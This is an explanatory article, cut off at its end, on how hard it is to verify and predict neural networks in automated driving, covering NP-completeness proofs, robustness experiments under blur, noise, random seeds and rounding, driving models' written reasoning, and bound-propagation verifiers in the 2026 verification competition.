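N ReLUs have 2ᴺ conceivable on/off patterns, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that real networks produce far fewer patterns than the theoretical maximum. But the number of patterns can grow very quickly with the number of inputs, and a camera image has tens of thousands of inputs, so listing the regions of a camera network is impractical.

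### Why checking a network is NP-complete

A checker might not need to list every region. To find out whether some method could always avoid the explosion, computer scientists study reachability, the problem of deciding whether any allowed input to a network produces an output in a given set. In a driving system, that set could be the dangerous steering commands, which no allowed input should produce.

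Katz and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found flaws in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

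The short proof for reachability is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given this list, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. Katz and colleagues had proposed using an input as the proof, but did not show that a suitable input could always be written with a reasonable number of digits.

The other half of the argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network calculates "not x" as 1 − x, and "a or b or c" as

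1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. It then adds up the results for all the clauses. If there are 20 clauses, a total of 20 means that the input solves the puzzle.

Fractions can defeat this construction. The clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" contradict each other, but with A = 0.5 the network counts both as satisfied. Sälzer and Lange therefore add a small circuit for each input x that calculates

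z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The reachability question now asks for an input that gives the full total with every z equal to zero. A fast method for checking any ReLU network would thus solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

The problem remains hard even for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange proved the result for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm proved it for networks only four units wide in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026). However, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the time needed grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem's size.

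### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, such as networks built to encode a logic puzzle. A network trained to steer may be much easier to check. The hard cases don't depend on perfectly tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no exact method is fast on average for every network, even after a little random noise is added to the weights. But Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

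The result also does not prove that checking takes exponential time. Nobody has publicly settled whether every NP problem can be solved quickly, the question known as P versus NP, although *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes speculation about unpublished results. Many researchers used to assume that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted this with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables. OpenAI had announced a refutation a day earlier. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's result neither proves P equal to NP nor gives a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

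Checkers can also give up precision for speed, as bound propagation does. It quickly computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's output, but the range may be too wide to show whether the property being checked holds. Exact checks remain difficult for large networks, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit at a few million neurons.

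The proof must also hold for the network as it runs on the car's computer, which rounds numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) warns that rounding can invalidate a guarantee proved for exact arithmetic. For the usual linear conditions on inputs and outputs, the verification problem remains in NP when rounding is included.

For neural networks that process camera images, specifying the property to check may be harder than checking it. Even a faster checker would need a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody can write inequalities for "all pictures with a sofa in the lane". Bollig makes the same point about pictures of dogs and adds that someone who could write such a definition would probably not need a neural network.

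### Claims that AI behaviour is undecidable

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes the much stronger claim that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs meet a given standard, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every model. The paper relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

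*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out a proof that no checking program can decide, for every program, whether it answers every camera picture with a safe command. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P to the end and then returns safe commands. If P never finishes, the new program never returns a command. A checker that worked for every program could therefore tell whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

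This argument requires a program that might run forever. A feed-forward network, in which numbers pass once from input to output without loops, stops after a fixed number of operations, so the argument does not apply to it. Bollig proves that properties of ReLU networks expressible in linear arithmetic are decidable. A checker could go through all 2ᴺ on/off patterns and solve the linear equations and inequalities for each. If the inputs are digital images, it could also run the network on every possible image. Both methods would eventually finish, but they are far too slow to use on a driving network.

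Rice's theorem also rules out only a single method that works for all programs. It does not prevent a proof that a particular program is safe. Melo and colleagues recommend designing AI systems that always halt. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further, arguing that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

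*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that, for some transformers, the question of whether any input produces a given result is undecidable, but it becomes decidable once the input length is limited. A driving model that takes a fixed number of camera frames has such a limit. If the model also writes explanations, their length must be limited too for the question to be decidable.

### What changes when the network runs in a loop

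A car runs its network over and over, and each command affects the next input. Bournez and colleagues studied a simple version of this, in which a ReLU network of width four receives its own output as its next input. They asked whether the network can ever reach a given set of states from a given set of starting points:

- If the number of steps is at most T and the problem's size grows in proportion to T, the question is NP-complete.
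- If the problem states T as an ordinary binary number, the question is NEXP-complete, which rules out any method that is always fast. A billion steps take only 30 binary digits to write, so a very short problem can describe a very long run.
- If there is no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable.

The undecidable case depends on unlimited time and memory. The construction stores a computer's entire memory in the digits of a single number, so it needs numbers with infinitely many digits. A network whose state is four ordinary 32-bit numbers has only 2¹²⁸ possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat the same sequence of states. A safety check also normally covers a limited period, such as the next ten seconds, which is 100 steps at ten decisions a second.

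Bournez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of proving a guarantee depends on the depth of the network or the number of steps, and that making the network narrower does not remove it. Their system does not include roads, weather or other drivers, so a proof about a real car would also have to cover every possible state of these at each step.

### Unpredictable, random and unexplained behaviour

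PilotNet always gives the same steering for identical pixels. It is therefore not unpredictable in the sense of behaving randomly, which is what people sometimes mean when they call neural networks unpredictable. Adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that cause large changes in the output, are also repeatable. Some newer models use random numbers to propose several paths, but engineers can record those numbers and reproduce the result. Randomness does not necessarily make prediction difficult either, since the average of a million die rolls is easy to predict even though no single roll is.

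Unexplained behaviour is also a separate problem. A checker that goes through every on/off pattern can prove that a small network never steers beyond a certain angle, even if nobody knows why the network steers as it does. In the braking example, the car hits the wall even though the explanation is complete and anyone can calculate the network's output at any speed.

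## Experiments on what changes a trained network's output

The designers of a driving network know its structure, training data and test score. They also specify its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is meant for. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that this specification can include rain or a junction but cannot list the pixel patterns they produce, because the possible combinations are practically infinite. Experiments show that all this information does not fully determine a trained network's output, which can change when the picture is slightly blurred, when developers repeat the training, when a different processor does the arithmetic, or when the network writes out its reasons first.

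### How tiny changes add up

Suppose that a network's output y is simply a weighted sum of n pixel values. Someone changes every value by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Then

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

change in y = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Every term pushes the output in the same direction, so the total grows with the number of pixel values. PilotNet receives 40,755 of them. If every weight had a size of 0.0001 and each value moved by one of 255 brightness steps (ε = 1/255), the output would change by 0.016. On a straight road, where the output should be zero, the car would start a turn with a radius of about 63 metres, although nobody could see the difference in the picture.

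If the same changes had random signs, most would cancel out. The total would typically be about 200 times smaller, which corresponds to a radius of more than 12 kilometres. Random noise therefore usually does far less harm than a change that someone has calculated.

The weights in this example are invented, and PilotNet is not a single weighted sum. But the same calculation applies to a ReLU network as long as the changed picture stays in the same linear region.

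*Off the Rails* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on DiffusionDrive, a planner that scores a set of candidate paths and chooses the best. In the published examples, the altered images look almost identical to the originals, but the planner switches from a safe path in its lane to one that causes a collision. A small change in the scores can be enough, because the planner switches to an entirely different path as soon as another candidate scores highest. To do this to a real car, an attacker would have to alter the images between the camera and the network. Ordinary fog and dirt don't change pixels in the most harmful combination, as the attack is designed to do, so their effects have to be measured separately.

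### Blur, darkness and noise

DeepTest, a testing tool from 2018, applied a form of paired test to steering networks. It altered road pictures in ways that should hardly affect the steering, for example by adding blur, rain or fog, and checked whether the steering changed. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, did something similar with current driving models, most of them built on vision-language models. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes in which a model plans a path for the next four seconds. The score for each scene is

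score = 100 × G × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12,

where P stands for progress, T for keeping enough time before a possible collision and C for comfort. G is a safety factor that can drop to zero if the path causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

| Model | Clean | Blurred | Half brightness | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 90.88 | 91.03 | 90.72 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | 89.24 | 90.40 | 90.47 |
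| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.71 | 87.34 | 90.18 | 89.44 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 88.22 | 87.98 | 89.35 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 84.20 | 80.41 | 86.99 |
| NoRD (imitation only) | 76.57 | 75.12 | 75.47 | 76.60 |

Most of the losses are modest, but they are averages across scenes, so a loss of three points can mean slightly worse driving everywhere or a collision in about three scenes out of a hundred. Small differences between paths can have large effects on the score. When Fu and colleagues sampled six plans per scene from one model, the best and worst plans in some scenes stayed within a metre of each other but differed by at least 50 points.

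Clean scores poorly predicted how the models ranked in bad conditions. Under simulated snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models swapped places. A small drop in score also does not necessarily show that a model is robust. The imitation-trained version of NoRD hardly reacted to noise, but Fu and colleagues found that it relied little on its camera. They measured this by replacing every picture with plain grey and recording how far the score fell.

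Training a small planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed pictures cut its average score loss under blur and dimming from 2.20 points to 0.38 and left its clean score unchanged. The benefit extended to motion blur but hardly to noise or image compression. Reinforcement learning then raised the planner's clean score but added back 0.46 points of the loss under blur and dimming. On blurred pictures, the planner made more progress but kept smaller safety margins. DriveBase+, the team's own model, kept more of the benefit because the team had also adapted its vision-language part to the altered pictures before the reinforcement learning.

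In *Lost in Fog*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) looked more closely at individual plans. They tested Alpamayo R1, an earlier Alpamayo model with ten billion weights, on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, adding simulated noise or fog or changing the brightness. Under the strongest noise, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. But in 70.6% of the scenes, the plan differed by more than 5 metres from the model's plan for the clean picture.

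The formula behind the 5-metre figure appears to combine the shifts at all 64 points of the path. If so, a uniform shift of s metres would count as √64 × s = 8s, and a result of 5 metres would correspond to about 0.6 metres at each point. A shift of that size can matter in a narrow lane, but it does not support the researchers' suggestion that the car could cross several lanes. The comparison still shows that an average can stay fairly steady while most individual plans change, because some plans move towards the recorded path and others away from it.

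The average error increased most at stop signals (by up to 0.36 metres) and behind other vehicles (by up to 0.34 metres). With clean pictures, the model had been most accurate when following another vehicle, but that accuracy did not show how heavily the model depended on a clear view.

Effects can also appear suddenly as conditions get worse. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports on a driving model whose average path error was 0.39 metres on clean pictures and 0.40 metres after moderate darkening. Severe darkening raised the error to 0.91 metres and the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.46%. Tests at only the milder levels would have suggested that darkness makes little difference.

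All these measurements come from artificially altered recordings, so the models' errors never affected their later inputs. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that little research has tested such alterations in a real car under closed-loop control, particularly across several kinds of sensor.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random numbers. In training, it usually determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with different seeds therefore produce different networks from the same design and data.

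D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined how much these networks differ. Many networks have almost the same low average error on data like their training data, and training returns one of them. An ordinary test measures only this error, so it cannot identify the network that would behave most sensibly on other kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A network that learned a shortcut and one that learned the right rule can do equally well on the test, and the seed can influence which one training returns.

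They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the seed, and tested them on ordinary and altered photographs.

| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
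| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on unaltered ones. A network's accuracy on unaltered photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, was far more accurate on photographs with changed contrast, averaging 46.2%. Its copies still varied by 1.9 points on those photographs, compared with only 0.1 points on unaltered ones.

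Pixelation was a bigger problem than the seed in this experiment. It cut every ResNet-50's accuracy by more than half, and the seed only affected how much further accuracy fell. In driving, the seed has also affected which kind of mistake a network makes. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks trained with different seeds on the same ten hours of simulated driving. In dense traffic, with an unfamiliar town and weather, one network often ran into other vehicles. The other crashed less but often stopped for no reason and ran out of time.

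The researchers reported variation in success rates of up to 42% in dense traffic over 12 training runs. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced the variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. Some of the variation came from significant randomness in the simulator rather than from training, but repeated tests of the finished network had a standard deviation of at most 8 points, which is too small to explain all of the variation.

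*CLOVER* (2026) reports that three training runs of one recent planner differed by less than 0.02 points on NAVSIM. The score is therefore repeatable, but the three networks might still respond differently to an unfamiliar obstacle. D'Amour's networks also had nearly identical scores on the ordinary test, yet they differed on unfamiliar inputs.

Some results hold across seeds. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) measures how much planners benefit when their training data include drives through the places used for testing. DiffusionDrive scored 6.01 points higher with such data than without. The researchers trained three networks on each version of the data and compared all nine pairs, and the advantage ranged from 5.39 to 6.55 points. For a second planner, LTF, it ranged from 2.84 to 4.86 points. Both planners gained from familiar streets in every pair, but a single pair of training runs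 would have given only a rough estimate of the gain.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognition model six times from identical starting weights, using different random seeds. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a collection of recordings from elsewhere. The run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on that collection.

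Because the starting weights were the same, the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained when the researchers turned dropout off, so the order of the examples probably caused much of it. A larger and more varied training set reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on differences in accuracy between groups of speakers. More passes through the same data did not reduce this effect.

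Carmakers regularly retrain their networks, for example to correct a fault. Even if the developers change only the random seed, the new network may match the old one's test score but behave differently in situations outside the test.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The network that engineers analyse can also differ from the one in the car even if both have identical weights, because computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer that uses single precision, a common 32-bit number format, gets 0. The format holds only 24 significant binary digits, so the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1, which is 16,777,217, to 16,777,216. Double precision, with 64 bits, gives the right answer here but fails at larger numbers, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0. Doing the same calculation in a different order, as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, gives 1.

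A neural network adds up millions of products, and the order of addition affects the result. Graphics processors divide these sums among many small units and combine the partial results. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of pictures processed at once, and it can vary between runs on the same machine.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can break the guarantees of two verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of networks. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved more generally that a verifier can correctly calculate limits on the exact mathematical network's output, allow for its own rounding errors, and still miss an output that the deployed network produces by adding numbers in a different order. They also built digit-recognition networks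 deliberately sensitive to such differences, and no verifier they tested detected the problem in all of them.

For ordinary steering, the differences are usually negligible. A single rounding in single precision changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. That would change a 50-metre turning radius by about 3 micrometres, and an error a thousand times larger would change it by 3 millimetres. Most networks are not built to magnify rounding errors, so the experiment by Szász and colleagues is not evidence that these errors normally cause cars to swerve.

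Rounding can change a network's choice when the options have almost equal scores. Suppose a planner scores passing an obstacle on the left at 0.7314159 and passing it on the right at 0.7314158. Adding the same products in another order could reverse the choice. A model that writes out its reasons makes many such choices, because it selects one piece of text after another and each selection affects what follows. Engineers trying to reproduce an incident on an office computer could get a different plan from the one the car followed. Cars may also use shorter number formats to save time and power, which makes the rounding errors larger.

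Rounding matters for a formal proof if the proven limit is very close to a dangerous output. Szász and colleagues explain that bound propagation gives valid limits for the deployed network if the car always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers have a set number of decimal or binary places, is another option because its rounding error has a known limit. Either way, the proof depends on the car's computer as well as the network, and a new processor or software library could invalidate it.

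### Reasons that make a model more cautious

Developers of driving models hope that written reasoning will make the models' decisions better and easier to understand. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested one kind, counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened if something had been different. In this study, that meant explaining which cause's absence would have prevented an accident.

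The researchers trained two versions each of five vision-language models, with one to seven billion weights, on videos of accidents and normal driving. Both versions described the scene and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going, but one also wrote a counterfactual explanation before choosing. The table shows how often each version chose correctly when the right answer was to stop or to keep going.

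| Model | Stop, without reasoning | Stop, with reasoning | Keep going, without reasoning | Keep going, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4% | 26.2% | 78.0% | 67.2% |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3% | 26.5% | 83.2% | 78.8% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1% | 27.8% | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7% | 45.7% | 59.3% | 45.1% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 53.8% |

All five models became better at stopping when necessary and worse at continuing when it was safe. Greater caution would produce this result even without better understanding, which is why tests such as CORE-100 check both sides of a pair. On videos of normal driving, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 25% of cases without the reasoning and 69% with it. Reinforcement learning did not remove the difference.

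Next, Oh and Lee checked whether the reasoning directed the models' attention to the cause of the accident. They used a method that estimates which parts of the video influenced each word, and compared these areas with the location of the object that caused the accident. They measured the overlap as the area common to both divided by the total area the two cover. For the decisions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the overlap was 17.4% without reasoning and 17.5% with it. After reinforcement learning, the versions with reasoning had slightly more overlap, but it remained low.

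Oh and Lee also hid parts of the video, because a map of this kind does not prove that a decision depends on the highlighted object. They hid the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-3B without reasoning changed its decision in about 46% of cases whichever of the three was hidden. With reasoning, it changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 52% when background was hidden.

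InternVL2-2B was slightly more selective, changing its output in 45% of cases when the cause was removed and 40% when irrelevant objects were removed. But it showed a similar gap without the reasoning, so the reasoning did not produce it. A model that changes its output in almost half of all cases when some background is removed is very unstable, and this instability could hide a weak sensitivity to the real cause. Still, the results provide no evidence that the written reasons made the models depend more on the objects that mattered.

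Oh and Lee then inserted text into videos of normal driving to see whether words about danger caused the excessive caution. The version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reasoning wrongly stopped or slowed down in 72% of cases after text about hazards and in 79% after harmless text, so the mention of danger cannot by itself explain the effect.

### Why reasoning can still improve driving scores

Priyadershi and Frtunikj obtained a more favourable result with Alpamayo R1, a model that writes causal explanations for its driving decisions. With the full explanation, its average path error was 11.8% lower than when they cut the text off after one token, the unit in which language models produce text. The error fell with clean images and under all eight kinds of disturbance, and it fell most for lane changes. But NVIDIA had trained the model to write explanations, so cutting them off put it in conditions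 it was not trained for. The experiment shows that this model plans better with its explanations than without them, but not that a model trained without explanations would plan worse.

*DriveFoundry* suggests that training on causal explanations could also help a model plan. Xiaomi trained a model with 0.8 billion weights jointly on perception, causal relations, planning, predicting what comes next and judging possible actions. Compared with training on fewer tasks, this cut the error of the best of six planned paths by about 54% over five seconds, although the model did no additional reasoning while driving. The extra tasks may have taught it more useful ways of representing a scene. Because Xiaomi trained the model on all the tasks together, it is unclear how much the causal explanations contributed.

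These findings are consistent with Oh and Lee's, because writing text can improve a plan on average even if the plan does not depend on the object that the text names. An apparent improvement can also come from extra caution. Oh and Lee compared models trained with and without an existing collection of counterfactual driving examples. In scenes where the recorded car had moved at least half a metre to the left, the model trained without these examples moved that far sideways in 32% of cases, and the model trained with them did so in only 11%. Most recorded paths in such benchmarks are nearly straight, so a model that rarely turns can have a low average error.

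The models in Oh and Lee's main experiments were also small, with at most seven billion weights compared with 34 billion in all of Alpamayo 2 Super, and they explained past accidents instead of planning ahead. Larger models might rely more on the reasons they give. But caution increased most in the two largest of the five models, so size alone may not solve the problem. Researchers could test this by hiding the object named in a larger model's explanation and checking whether its plan changes more than when they hide something irrelevant.

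### From explaining decisions to forecasting them

Interpretability research studies how a network arrives at its outputs. An attention map helps explain a decision the network has already made. To forecast the network's behaviour, engineers would have to predict which situations it will fail in, then test those predictions. The attention maps in Oh and Lee's study would have been a poor basis for this, because they looked almost the same for models that made very different decisions. Linear probes, like those in the orbit experiments, also cannot establish what the output depends on.

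Developers can forecast some average behaviour without looking inside the network. In tests by Fu and colleagues, models that came to depend more on their cameras after reinforcement learning also tended to lose more points on altered pictures. The grey-picture test could therefore help developers predict which models need extra testing. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that each increase of 10 in the noise level added about 0.05 metres to the average path error. This estimate rests on only four noise levels and does not predict which individual plans will go wrong.

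One experiment tested whether a change in the model's explanation could warn that an individual plan had shifted. In one case, noise changed the explanation from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to keeping the lane because nothing needed attention. Plans shifted by an average of 4.1 metres on the combined measure when the explanation stayed exactly the same, and by 21.8 metres when it changed. That is very roughly half a metre at each point, compared with nearly three metres. With mild noise, the explanation changed in 79% of the large shifts and only 4% of the smaller ones.

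The warning was least useful under the strongest noise, where 85% of warnings were correct but warning every time would have been correct in 71% of cases. It also missed more than a third of the large shifts in the model's plan, because its explanations stayed fluent when the plan changed. The explanations sounded equally confident whether the picture was clear or not.

Part of the link between text and plan may also come from chance. Alpamayo R1 uses random numbers to choose its words. The researchers used the same seed for the clean and the altered picture, but a tiny change in the picture can still lead to a different word, which then affects the rest of the text. Running the same clean picture with several seeds would show how often the explanation and the plan change together when only the seed differs.

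A more basic problem is that a car on the road has no clean copy of a foggy picture for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small network to recognise explanations that tend to accompany bad plans, but they have not yet tested either method. Even if one works, it will warn only after the model has received the picture and produced an explanation. That may help a car slow down, but engineers cannot use it to learn beforehand which roads the car cannot handle.

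## Proofs about a steering network's outputs

Engineers can use bound propagation to learn something about a network's behaviour before the car drives. If the output limits it calculates for a set of inputs lie within a safe range, no input in the set can produce a dangerous command.

### A network small enough to bound by hand

Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

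Up to x = 1, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x. Above that, both ReLUs are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation, interval arithmetic, carries only the smallest and largest possible values through each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so the difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct but three times as wide as the true range. To reach −1, x would have to be 0 in one ReLU and 2 in the other, and interval arithmetic doesn't record that both receive the same x.

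Linear bounds do keep track of it. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, or envelopes. If a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. A ReLU whose input never changes sign needs no envelopes, because it is already a straight line.

In the example, ReLU(x) is exactly x. The other ReLU has the input z = x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, so its upper line is (z + 1)/2 = x/2. With α = 1, its lower line is x − 1. This gives

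y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0

y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1,

which is the true range. The choice of α matters here, since α = 0 would have given an upper limit of 2. For a deep network, the program starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only the inputs are left. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, this takes about as long as calculating the network's gradient, a routine step in training.

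Linear bounds are not always exact, but splitting the input range generally tightens them. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 if z runs from −1 to 1, and 0.05 if z runs from −0.1 to 0.1. Over a narrower input range, fewer ReLUs switch, and those that don't switch add no error. Splitting even helps interval arithmetic. If we cut the example's input range into pieces 0.1 wide and combine the results, interval arithmetic gives 0 to 1.1 instead of −1 to 2.

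### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can settle every question of the kind it handles, given enough time. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. For example, y in the small network is always above −0.5, but interval arithmetic over the whole range cannot prove it, because the lower bound it computes is −1.

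Branch and bound closes this gap. The verifier calculates bounds for each piece of the input range, sets aside the pieces where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest. In the example, one cut at x = 1 is enough, because interval arithmetic then gives a lower limit of 0 on both sides. A verifier can also split on a ReLU, treating the "on" and "off" cases separately.

Most verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. If the claim were that y is always below 0.9, a quick search would refute it by finding x = 1. If the search finds nothing, the verifier works until it has a proof or runs out of time. It can run out of time even on small networks because the problem is NP-complete, so an undecided case is not evidence that the network is dangerous.

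### From Reluplex to CROWN

In 2017, *Reluplex* introduced a verifier that extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, to ReLUs. It splits on a ReLU only when necessary. The paper reports tests on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Together, the networks used less than 3 MB and could replace a 2 GB table of manoeuvres.

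One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. A low score counts in favour of that advice. Reluplex proved the property for 41 networks in 394,517 seconds, about 2.7 hours each on average, and timed out on the other four. It used about 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns of a single network.

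The tool also found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Another property failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property had been too strict, which is a kind of mistake a verifier cannot detect. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, so its developers did not guarantee that its proofs were sound.

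*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the straight-line envelopes described above separately for each unit. On one processor core, it took about a minute to calculate bounds for a network with more than 10,000 units. It solved an easier problem than Reluplex, finding an amount by which an image can safely change but not the largest such amount. Its successor, α,β-CROWN, also searches for the best values of α and adds branch and bound. It can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

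### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition for these tools still includes the ACAS Xu networks, so it shows clear progress since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6, and the French tool PyRAT came third. All three solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case.

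The table shows the winner's results on five sets of networks.

| Networks | Weights | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image-recognition network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
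| Image generators with a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

A network's size alone evidently does not decide whether a proof succeeds. α,β-CROWN proved all the VGG16 cases, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer cases, had also removed the easy ones.

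The traffic-sign results are the least encouraging for driving. In 36 of the 45 cases, α,β-CROWN found a permitted change to the picture that made the network misclassify it. In the other nine, no tool proved that the network classifies the picture correctly under every permitted change. These networks store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save computing power, so the results may not apply to ordinary sign recognition.

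Verifiers can themselves have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and Vibecheck gave none. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than any other tool, but it gave 10 incorrect answers elsewhere, so some of these proofs may also be wrong. The transformer set would reveal few false proofs, because its makers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples.

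Rounding also makes it harder to tell whether a property has been proved or refuted. In a set of 50 cases about an adaptive cruise control network, α,β-CROWN reported 34 as proved and Vibecheck reported 17 as refuted. These add up to 51, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least one case, but neither lost points. This is probably because a counterexample that falls short of breaking the property by at most 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

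### Steering networks in fog, darkness and low sun

Most of the competition's problems concern small, arbitrary changes to pixels. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (September 2026) tried to prove a property more relevant to drivers, that a network still steers properly when visibility gets worse.

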